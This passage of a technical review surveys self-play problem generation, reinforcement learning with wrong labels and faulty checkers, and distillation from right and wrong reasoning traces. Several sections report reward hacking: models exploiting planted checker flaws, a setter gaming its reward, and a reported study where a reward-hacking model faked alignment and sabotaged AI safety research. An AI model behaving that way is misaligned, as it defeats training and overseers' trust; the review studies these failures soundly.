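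*MathSmith* relies on indirect signs of quality instead of checking the answer. Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *MathSmith*, give an 8-billion-parameter setter five random concepts from an online mathematics encyclopedia and have it plan a problem in exactly five steps. A fixed, stronger model then attempts the problem five times. The setter's reward has two parts:

- **Structure:** 0.7 for the correct format, plus up to 0.3 for having five planning steps.
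- **Reasoning:** 0.7 times the average length of the stronger model's traces, as a fraction of the maximum, plus 0.3 if more than half of its answers agree.

Long traces serve as a sign of difficulty, and agreement as a sign that the problem is clear. Before reinforcement learning, 71.5% of the setter's problems were usable, meaning that they had the right format and the stronger model could give a valid answer. Rewarding structure and length raised this to 84.9%, and adding the reward for agreement raised it to 95.4%, but no independent check showed that the answers were correct. The reward for agreement mainly reduced the share of unusable problems and did not make the problems more useful for training. Students averaged 36.6% on hard tests whether or not the setter's training included this reward, up from 30.3% with the untrained setter's problems.

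Zhan and colleagues used the problems for distillation, with the stronger model writing the solutions. In the long-trace setting, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 71.8% on three hard tests, compared with 68.2% when trained on the best existing dataset of the same size. Almost all of that lead comes from three more correct answers on two 30-question AIME papers, so it may be partly luck. Length is also an imperfect sign of difficulty, since a tedious calculation can take many tokens but little insight.

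### When valid problems teach nothing useful

Even a perfect checker can't show whether a problem is worth solving. Bailey and colleagues studied this with Lean, which rules out false proofs. Starting with a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, they tried to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem still unproved, the setter wrote a simpler, related one, and the solver attempted both eight times each.

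A third copy of the model, called the guide, rates the setter's theorem for its relevance to the unproved one (0 to 5), the complexity of its conclusion (0 to 4) and whether it has unnecessary premises (0 or 1). The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − unnecessary premises)

but it is zero if the complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary premises scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. One that concludes "A or B or C", with three unrelated parts, scores zero however relevant it is. The setter's reward is this score times 1 − s, and it gets nothing for theorems that the solver never proves or that are among the easiest 30% in the batch.

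Without the guide, the setter eventually earned rewards for useless theorems. More than 80% of its conclusions were lists of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% in the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. Proving any one alternative proves the theorem, so the difficulty probably lay in finding one that could be proved. The solver got more training problems this way but proved fewer of the original theorems.

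The guide kept conclusions close to their original length and form. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the fit's uncertainty of about 1.1 points, but the version with the guide was also ahead throughout training. Showing the setter the unproved theorem mattered more. When the setter had neither the theorem nor the guide, the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone.

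Bailey and colleagues had to revise the guide's instructions by hand to penalise flaws they saw in the problems from a long trial run. A setter could still write problems with flaws that the instructions don't mention.

### When the problems become too similar

Once a setter finds a type of problem that earns a high reward, it can keep writing that type. R-Zero discourages this by grouping the questions in a batch by shared wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. For example, each question in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 28.7. The penalty can still miss repetition, because two questions can require the same method without sharing many words.

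Another remedy is to give the setter varied starting material. Lai and colleagues supplied a different function for each integral. At the end of the first round, they asked for ten problems from each of 33 functions and got 249 valid ones, of which only 102 were distinct. The same integral rarely came from two different functions, so much of the variety came from the starting material rather than the setter. Before each later round, they enlarged the stock of functions by half, choosing new ones that differed most from the existing ones. They did not test how much this contributed.

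Freezing the setter prevents it from drifting towards useless problems, but its problems become too easy as the solver improves. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a frozen setter produced fewer theorems of suitable difficulty over time. It still gave better results than no setter, but worse results than a trained setter, even one without the guide. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this by having a frozen model repeatedly revise its problems in response to the solver's results. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps training the setter, as in R-Zero, but shows it a few human-written examples.

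The solver's attempts can also lose variety. With one common training method, the solver in Bailey and colleagues' experiment soon gave nearly the same proof every time, so it proved each theorem either always or never. The setter then received no reward and stopped learning, and the final result was no better than without a setter. Training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved in at most half its attempts kept its answers varied and gave the setter something to learn from.

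### Building problems from ones the solver can't solve

Lu and colleagues developed MagicBeanStalk after finding that most existing mathematics problems gave gpt-oss-120b no training signal. The method starts with problems that this model failed in all eight attempts. Several stronger models try each problem until an answer matches the known one. One of these models then breaks the solution into up to three easier problems, and may break those down further.

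The method tests whether the easier problems are useful. It takes a weaker model that never solved the original problem, shows it the easier ones with their solutions, and has it try the original again. If no tested model improves, the stronger model has to break the problem down differently. Once a breakdown works, the stronger model writes harder versions of the smallest problems and combines them into a new problem with the same structure as the original. The method keeps the new problem if gpt-oss-120b gets it right in one to seven of eight attempts and at least one right answer fits within the length limit.

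In a preliminary trial, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of 98 previously unsolved problems at least once when shown a single easier problem with its solution. Luck can't explain much of this, because the model solved only 9.5% of a larger set of about 1,250 unsolved problems when it just tried again. MagicBeanStalk produced at least one suitable new problem for 74.7% of the problems in the larger set. Asking the stronger models directly for variations produced a suitable problem for 43.8%, and the variations were often superficial.

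Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on different sets of problems and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks, with two limits on the length of its answers:

| Training problems | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Existing problems of suitable difficulty | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Direct variations of hard problems | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 |

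All the training used the shorter limit. The gain from MagicBeanStalk shrinks from 8.3 points to 1.5 with the longer limit, so much of the improvement came from learning to finish within 16,000 tokens. Reasoning also appears to have improved, since the model's score on 47 harder competition problems with the longer limit rose from 16.2% before training to 27.1% after.

The answers to the new mathematics problems are less certain than a Lean proof. When three leading models examined 150 of the problems, all three rejected 8%, and a majority confirmed 80%. The training also helped the model solve the problems that had served as starting points. It solved 25.0% of them at least once, slightly more than the 23.2% solved after training on direct variations.

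### How long the gains last

MathSmith and MagicBeanStalk can't show how long a setter and solver can keep improving each other. MathSmith trains its setter against a fixed model. For MagicBeanStalk, Lu and colleagues generated the problems once, using stronger models that did not change.

Among the methods that train both the problem writer and the solver, R-Zero stopped improving soonest. Its 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, the 1.7-billion-parameter model after two and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, an exact checker prevented a decline over three rounds, but the gains still shrank quickly. Their solver gained 20.0 points on integrals in the first round, 2.9 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Its pass@8 did not rise in the third round, which suggests that the last gain came from greater reliability rather than new ability.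 In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on tests similar to its training tasks, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps.

In the longest run, by Bailey and colleagues, the solver was still proving new theorems after 200 rounds. By then the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, and one success was enough, so this doesn't make it the better prover. The results on the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never proved in 4 million attempts are more informative. With the setter and guide, the model proved almost 10% of them, though it took twice as many attempts. Even so, the fitted curve levels off with about a third of the original theorems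 still unproved.

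## Reinforcement learning experiments with wrong answers and faulty checkers

R-Zero's solver kept improving when only about half of its answer keys were correct. A 2025 experiment suggested that correct answers hardly matter in reinforcement learning for some models. Later work traced much of that result to behavior particular to one model family and to test questions that were probably in its training data.

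### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and varied the reward. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. After 300 steps, its score had risen by:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the true answer | 29.1 points |
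| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Matching that most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from most of these rewards, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when trained without correct answers. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

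Coin-flip rewards change the model in a consistent direction even though the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues favour clipping, the rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, as the explanation. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token whose probability has risen by more than 20% can still be pushed down but not further up, so the average push is downwards. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the average push is upwards. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two pushes roughly balance. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the upward push ever applies. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely.

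Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any reinforcement learning. The same opening lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 21.6 points. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and the outcome varied by chance from run to run.

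The use of code can't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward no longer produced a gain, but rewarding wrong answers still improved performance on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. They also suggest that a model must at least produce a readable final answer to match any answer key.

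Shao and colleagues state in a February 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards can occur without real improvement in capability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control.

### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test questions had leaked into Qwen2.5's original training data. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters managed 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and correctly answered 2%.

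This is strong evidence of leakage, because the missing text often contains numbers that nobody could deduce. It doesn't show that leakage caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a procedural generator that builds arithmetic expressions with a chosen number of steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The expressions are random and new, so the model can't have memorised their answers.

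Many answers have long decimal parts, which a model almost never gets exactly right. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the true answer is 8,586.0 and the model answers 8,586.4, the absolute error costs 0.2 and the relative error almost nothing, so the reward is about 0.8.

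Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded with the longer expressions. When the researchers inverted the reward, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

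The experiment shows that random rewards don't teach this model arithmetic. It is a weaker test of the leakage explanation, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Long decimal calculations may give the model less opportunity to use the habits that random rewards strengthen. However, the small gains on AIME 2025 also suggest leakage. Wu and colleagues also found that the untrained model scored much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that level.

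The clipping and leakage explanations can both be true, since a memorised answer is also one the model strongly prefers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall, but it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly after, which partly assumes the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and finds that clipping mainly makes the model's output less varied. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, partly because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models. They report that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, so the same doubts apply to much of the research on faulty checkers.

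### Training on labels that really are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used in that experiment and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had marked a correct answer wrong because it was written in a different form.

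They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and a second model to find the labels that matched. Removing these cut the data by 16.4%, to 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of the second model's decisions found no errors, but a few correct labels may remain. If the true share of correct labels had been 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more of them only about 1% of the time. Any that remain would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

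Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the filtered set and, for comparison, on correct labels. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for format, so it had learned nothing useful from the labels. It outperformed the untrained model only on single attempts. With several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

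The wrong labels were also easy to match because they came from the model's own frequent mistakes. Average rewards during training were 149% higher than with correct labels. The model soon settled on those mistakes and wrote shorter answers, which averaged 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 with correct labels.

Random labels were even worse. Training with arbitrary whole numbers as answer keys left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. In theory, a key that the model never produces does no harm, but a random number will occasionally match an answer. If this happens in one of 16 rollouts, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. These rare, strong updates towards arbitrary answers may explain the drop in accuracy.

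In mathematics, 10% wrong labels lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points, so "destructive" is a strong word for the effect of smaller error rates. With 50% wrong labels, ordinary GRPO and five variants, some designed to cope with errors, all scored about 3 to 7 points below GRPO with correct labels. One variant corrects for a known error rate, but it failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. The correction assumes that errors are random, whereas these labels followed the model's own mistakes.

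Random checker errors can do little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the checker was reliable. This agrees with the theory, since the checker was still right more often than wrong. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% of verdicts were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict.

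Zhu and Kang's second experiment is better evidence about ordinary data, because people had made the errors. The task was to turn a question into a database query, using examples from a public collection called BIRD. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected examples. Models trained on the original examples had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a corrected test set. The training set was small and the error rate very high, but the result held for models much larger than those in most of this research.

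### Correcting labels during training

Yang and colleagues are more optimistic. Their theory distinguishes wrong labels that a model sometimes produces as answers from those it never produces. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems, half with wrong labels. Early in training, the model's most common answer became correct more often on both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled problems. The mislabelled problems fell behind only later, so the model's earlier answers could help correct the labels.

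Their method, called online label refinement, replaces a label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of rollouts giving that answer has been rising over repeated passes through the data.
- The answer is also the one that has most often been the majority answer in earlier passes.

Suppose the stored key for the primes problem is 1,000, and the number of rollouts answering 77 rises from three to four to six out of eight. Both conditions hold, so 77 becomes the new key. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests when the wrong labels were answers the model was unlikely ever to produce. The untrained model scored 24.8.

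| Wrong labels | GRPO | With label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 |

With this kind of error, refinement almost completely removed the harm from having half the labels wrong. Across error rates from 10% to 90%, it raised mathematics scores by an average of 3.6 points, and by 3.9 points when the wrong labels were answers the model did produce. In these two cases, scores on three tests of science and general knowledge rose by 3.3 and 4.6 points respectively.

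These results are more compatible with Zhu and Kang's than they seem. Refinement works if the right answer gradually becomes the most common one. If 78 became the most common answer to the primes problem instead, the same rule would make 78 the key. Zhu and Kang's labels were mostly mistakes that the model already made often, so the majority answer would tend to match them. Yang and colleagues took their wrong labels from the model's current attempts, which probably made them less persistent than a fixed key based on its most common mistake. A developer can expect refinement to help with errors unrelated to the model's own weaknesses, such as typing mistakes, but much less with answer keys that a similar model wrote.

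### Tasks that nobody can complete

A checker can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Using a small model to recheck rejected answers raised the average score after training from 51.8 to 54.5. These wrongful rejections mostly slowed learning and lowered the final score somewhat, but did not teach the model anything false.

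For agents, the equivalent is a task that the environment makes impossible. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 500 small websites, including shops, banks and health services, each with 15 to 30 pages, a database and a list of tasks. The pages looked plausible, but the average site had 12.4 defects, such as links that led nowhere, products with different prices on two pages, or missing buttons that were needed for an order. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that a search could find a sequence of actions that completed them.

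The repair process first runs fixed checks, such as whether every link has a target and every displayed value exists in the database. Language models then check for problems of meaning, contradictions between pages and tasks with missing steps. The process repairs the most serious defects first, starting with those that other repairs depend on, and rechecks the affected pages. After three rounds, 90.7% of the tasks were feasible, and this eventually rose to 94.8%. People succeeded at the tasks 91.4% of the time on the repaired sites and 36.9% on the original ones, so the improvement does not depend only on the automated search.

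Zhang and colleagues then trained a small agent on the sites by reinforcement learning and tested it on sites it had not seen:

| Version of the process | Feasible tasks | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Without the check for feasibility | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| Complete, but with a reward only at the end of a task | 94.8% | 42.6% |

The agent's performance fell by 20.2 points without the feasibility check, probably because training on an impossible task penalises sensible actions along with poor ones. Correct environments were not enough by themselves, however. Removing the rewards for intermediate progress, such as filling in the right form, lowered performance by almost as much. The agent had fewer than 10 million parameters and was not a language model, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a reasoning model that has already learned how websites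 work.

### When a model learns to exploit the checker

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. The imaginary checker that accepts every response containing the word "therefore" would make this easy. The model would only have to come across the flaw by chance, without any intent to exploit it.

Egashira and colleagues planted different flaws in a checker for simple arithmetic problems. With a reliable checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. With one flaw that the model could exploit, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and with another it levelled off at 64.3%. A third flaw worked only half the time, and the model never came to rely on it, presumably because correct answers earned more reward.

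Using a reliable checker at every tenth step let the model that had levelled off keep learning, though more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the exploit.

Checkers that are language models are particularly vulnerable, but ordinary programs can be too. A program may test for something that usually accompanies a correct answer instead of testing correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of logic problems with such a checker. After about 250 training steps, the rewards no longer reflected how well models were solving the problems. A stricter program almost completely closed the gap between rewards and performance. For synthetic problems, this is a reason to test the conditions of the problem directly, as a good Sudoku checker does, and to compare the reward with a second, independent measure during training, since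 the reward alone will not reveal this kind of failure.

The damage may extend beyond the task. Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) reports that researchers gave a model general knowledge of reward hacking, then trained it on some of the programming environments the company uses for its own models. The model learned to exploit them, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained or rewarded. In about half of its responses on one test, it pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning privately about other goals. In 12% of cases on another, it tried to sabotage AI safety research. Later training on human preferences improved its behaviour in some situations but not others.

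One possible explanation is that the model learned a general lesson about what kind of assistant it was, because its earlier training had associated cheating with other bad conduct. Anthropic tested a mitigation based on this idea by instructing the model during training that exploiting the environment was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated as often as before, but the wider misbehaviour became much less common. Since the researchers had supplied the knowledge of reward hacking themselves, the experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The instruction doesn't fix the faulty checker, so the model still gets rewards for work it hasn't done.

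## How much correct answers matter in distillation

In reinforcement learning, the checker's verdict is the only new information the model gets, so a wrong answer key can seriously harm training. In distillation, the student also gets the teacher's reasoning, and the checker only decides which traces to keep. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this filter often helps little. How much it helps depends on what is wrong with the rejected traces and on whether the teacher is a stronger model than the student.

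DeepSeek did much to popularise the method in January 2025. It fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 training samples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning traces selected by rejection sampling. *DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after distillation and 47.0% after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a small model learns more from a strong teacher than from its own reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which had already been through a long reinforcement learning run. Since DeepSeek filtered the reasoning traces, the result also doesn't show whether filtering was necessary.

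### Testing the recipe one step at a time

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on such choices. For each, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on it, and tested the result on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The teacher was usually DeepSeek-R1.

In mathematics, it made no difference whether people or models had written the questions. Training on the best model-written source led to an average of 58.8 on the mathematics tests and training on the best human-written source led to 58.5, with a standard error of about one point. The choice of source mattered much more, as the source with the lowest overall average led to 38.6 on the same tests.

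Combining many sources didn't help. For programming questions, the two best sources gave an overall average of 41.3, compared with 37.0 for the best eight and 36.4 for the best sixteen. Guha and colleagues added sources in order of quality, so every increase in variety also brought in worse questions. The result shows that the added variety didn't make up for the lower quality. Variety could still have value, as it did in the reinforcement learning experiments, where new kinds of problem were more useful than additional problems of the same kind.

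To test answer filters, they had the teacher write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, the results were:

| Answers used for training | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 |
| A random half | 64.8 |
| The shortest answers | 63.7 |
| Answers that a GPT model accepted as correct | 61.4 |

Training on checked answers gave a lower score than training on randomly picked ones. No filter brought a significant improvement in programming or science either, so Guha and colleagues did not filter answers. Their final model, OpenThinker3-7B, was trained on 1.2 million examples and scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

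A filter can remove useful material along with the errors. It tends to reject answers to hard questions, where the teacher fails more often, and answers it can't verify. In an earlier version of the dataset, some questions asked for proofs, which a numerical checker can't verify. Removing these questions lowered the overall average from 41.9 to 39.4, although the second figure is uncertain enough that the drop could be due to chance.

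The same earlier dataset provides the best evidence for filtering. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 64.5 after training on verified answers and 62.1 after training on unverified ones. A 7-billion-parameter student did better with unverified answers, scoring 45.0 compared with 41.9 for verified ones. Nobody has established why, but the result suggests that findings from small students may not hold for large ones.

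Shortening the traces lowered the student's scores far more than leaving errors in them. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples averaging 11,593 tokens and removed the passages in which the teacher goes back over its work, which typically begin with words such as "wait". The student's average on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. The edit left only 328 tokens per trace, so it removed nearly all of the working, not just those passages. When they instead kept whole traces but dropped those longer than 8,192 tokens, the average was 42.3.

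### Correct traces from different teachers

A model that solves problems better does not always produce better training data. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But when Guha and colleagues used both models to answer the same kind of mathematics questions, training on QwQ-32B's traces led to an average of 71.6 on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for DeepSeek-R1's.

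*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 1.89 million questions. For every question, each of three teacher models generated answers until one passed an automatic check. The researchers then trained student models with 32 billion parameters, each on the answers of a single teacher.

| Test | AM-Thinking-v1 as teacher | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 |
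|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| MATH-500 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 59.6 | 57.0 |

All the traces had passed the same check, but the students' scores on AIME 2024 differed by more than 13 points. A correct answer is therefore a poor guide to how much a student can learn from the trace. Tian and colleagues point out that AM-Thinking-v1's traces varied more in length and had the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity can't fully explain the differences, since Qwen3's traces had slightly higher perplexity than DeepSeek-R1's but produced a better student on three of the four tests. Tian and colleagues developed AM-Thinking-v1, so an independent replication would be valuable.

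### Training only on wrong answers

A more direct test is to train one student on traces that reach the right answer and another on traces that don't. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model write 64 solutions to each problem. They picked one right and one wrong solution at random where both existed, and trained smaller models on either set or on solutions written by people. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the results were:

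| Test | Human solutions | Wrong traces | Right traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown, reaching a target number by arithmetic | none available | 16% | 36% |

Models trained on wrong traces scored higher than models trained on correct human solutions on all three tests where the comparison was possible. They matched models trained on right traces only on GSM8K, where each training set had just 594 examples. On Countdown, which requires an exact sequence of operations, models trained on right traces scored more than twice as high as those trained on wrong ones. Each figure is the best test score a model reached at any point in training. This favors runs whose scores fluctuate, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the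 Countdown gap is too large to explain this way.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that the model-written traces worked better than the human ones partly because they resemble what the student would write. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on either set of model-written ones. To test this explanation, they had the 27-billion-parameter model rephrase the human solutions without adding details. A 9-billion-parameter student trained on the rephrased solutions scored 37% on MATH-500, compared with 30% for the originals and 34% for the model-written traces with correct answers. But rephrasing reduced perplexity only slightly, from 4.00 to 3.87, so something else about the new wording may have helped.

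In October 2026, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, reported a larger test. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Four students trained on each set, with these average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Student | Before training | Right traces | Wrong traces |
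|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across all these students and two versions of the training loss, training on wrong traces produced 94.7% of the gain from training on right ones. The Llama model kept the least of its gain, about 79% with the usual loss. Yu and colleagues found similar results with a Gemma teacher, and with much longer traces from a Qwen3 teacher in thinking mode. With the Qwen3 teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5 after training on right traces and 44.4 after training on wrong ones.

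The wrong set had some advantages unrelated to correctness. It was 16% larger, and its problems were harder on average, because a problem the teacher never solved contributed 16 wrong traces and no right ones. With matched problems, the gap might be somewhat wider.

### What the students learned

Yu and colleagues' "behavioural hypothesis" is that the student mainly learns a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a long derivation through to the end. After training on wrong traces, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 34.6% of the problems in its training set, up from 13.1% and close to the 36.4% solved by the student trained on correct traces. If the student were memorising answers, training on wrong traces should have made it worse at those problems.

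Problems that the student can already solve can also be useful. Yu and colleagues selected 444 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model already solved at least seven times out of eight. Training on many traces for each gave nearly the same improvement as the 3,000 random problems. In another experiment, 500 problems with up to 128 traces each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with up to four each.

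The students' pass@16 scores support this reading. For the 4-billion-parameter student, average accuracy rose by about 24 points, while pass@16 rose only from 62.8 to 69.6 with right traces and to 69.5 with wrong ones. The student could already solve most of these problems in 16 attempts, and training chiefly made it more reliable. Three of the four students were base models, which have had little or no training in answering questions, so they had much to gain just from learning to present a complete solution. In reinforcement learning, rewarding only the answer format produces part of the same improvement. Correct answers may matter more for a student that already reasons reliably.

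Wrong traces can also supplement right ones. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 right traces, adding five times as many wrong ones raised the smallest student's average from 20.4 to 26.4. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew. Adding the wrong traces made the training set six times as large, so the result doesn't show that a wrong trace is as useful as another right one.

### How wrong a trace can be

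Many of the wrong traces in these experiments were nearly right. In one problem, the task is to find the product

8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004

Each fraction has the form (n + 1)/n, with n running from 1 to 501. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 502. One wrong trace contains the same pattern and a correct explanation of the cancellation, but it uses n from 2 to 502 and ends with 503/2. A student model that imitates this trace still learns to rewrite the fractions, look for cancellation and work through to a result.

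In a small check by Chandra and colleagues, the final answer only loosely reflected the quality of the working. Of ten traces from their Gemma teacher with wrong answers, six had only minor problems, while four of ten with right answers had fundamental flaws. One question asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. One trace reached the right answer, 9, by counting the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times. It missed the six programmes with only one mathematics course, but the six duplicates made up the difference.

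Training on traces that are wrong throughout harms the student. Chandra and colleagues had the teacher write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with correct traces in different proportions. The 2-billion-parameter student solved 12% of MATH-500 problems before this training.

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
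| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

At the start of training, the student model's loss was nearly the same on flawed traces (0.59) as on correct ones (0.57). Similarity to the student's own output is therefore not enough to make a trace useful.

A trace must also be about the problem in question. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models from scratch on word problems from a procedural generator called iGSM, which also writes a correct step-by-step solution for each problem. There was no teacher model. In one version, they gave each problem the solution to a different one. On problems with 15 operations, the hardest in the training data, the results were:

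| Training traces | Accuracy at 15 operations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% |
| Correct, but with the tokens in the first 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% |
| The same, with the first 30% shuffled | 74.9% |
| None, only the answer | 24.7% |
| From another problem | 19.9% |

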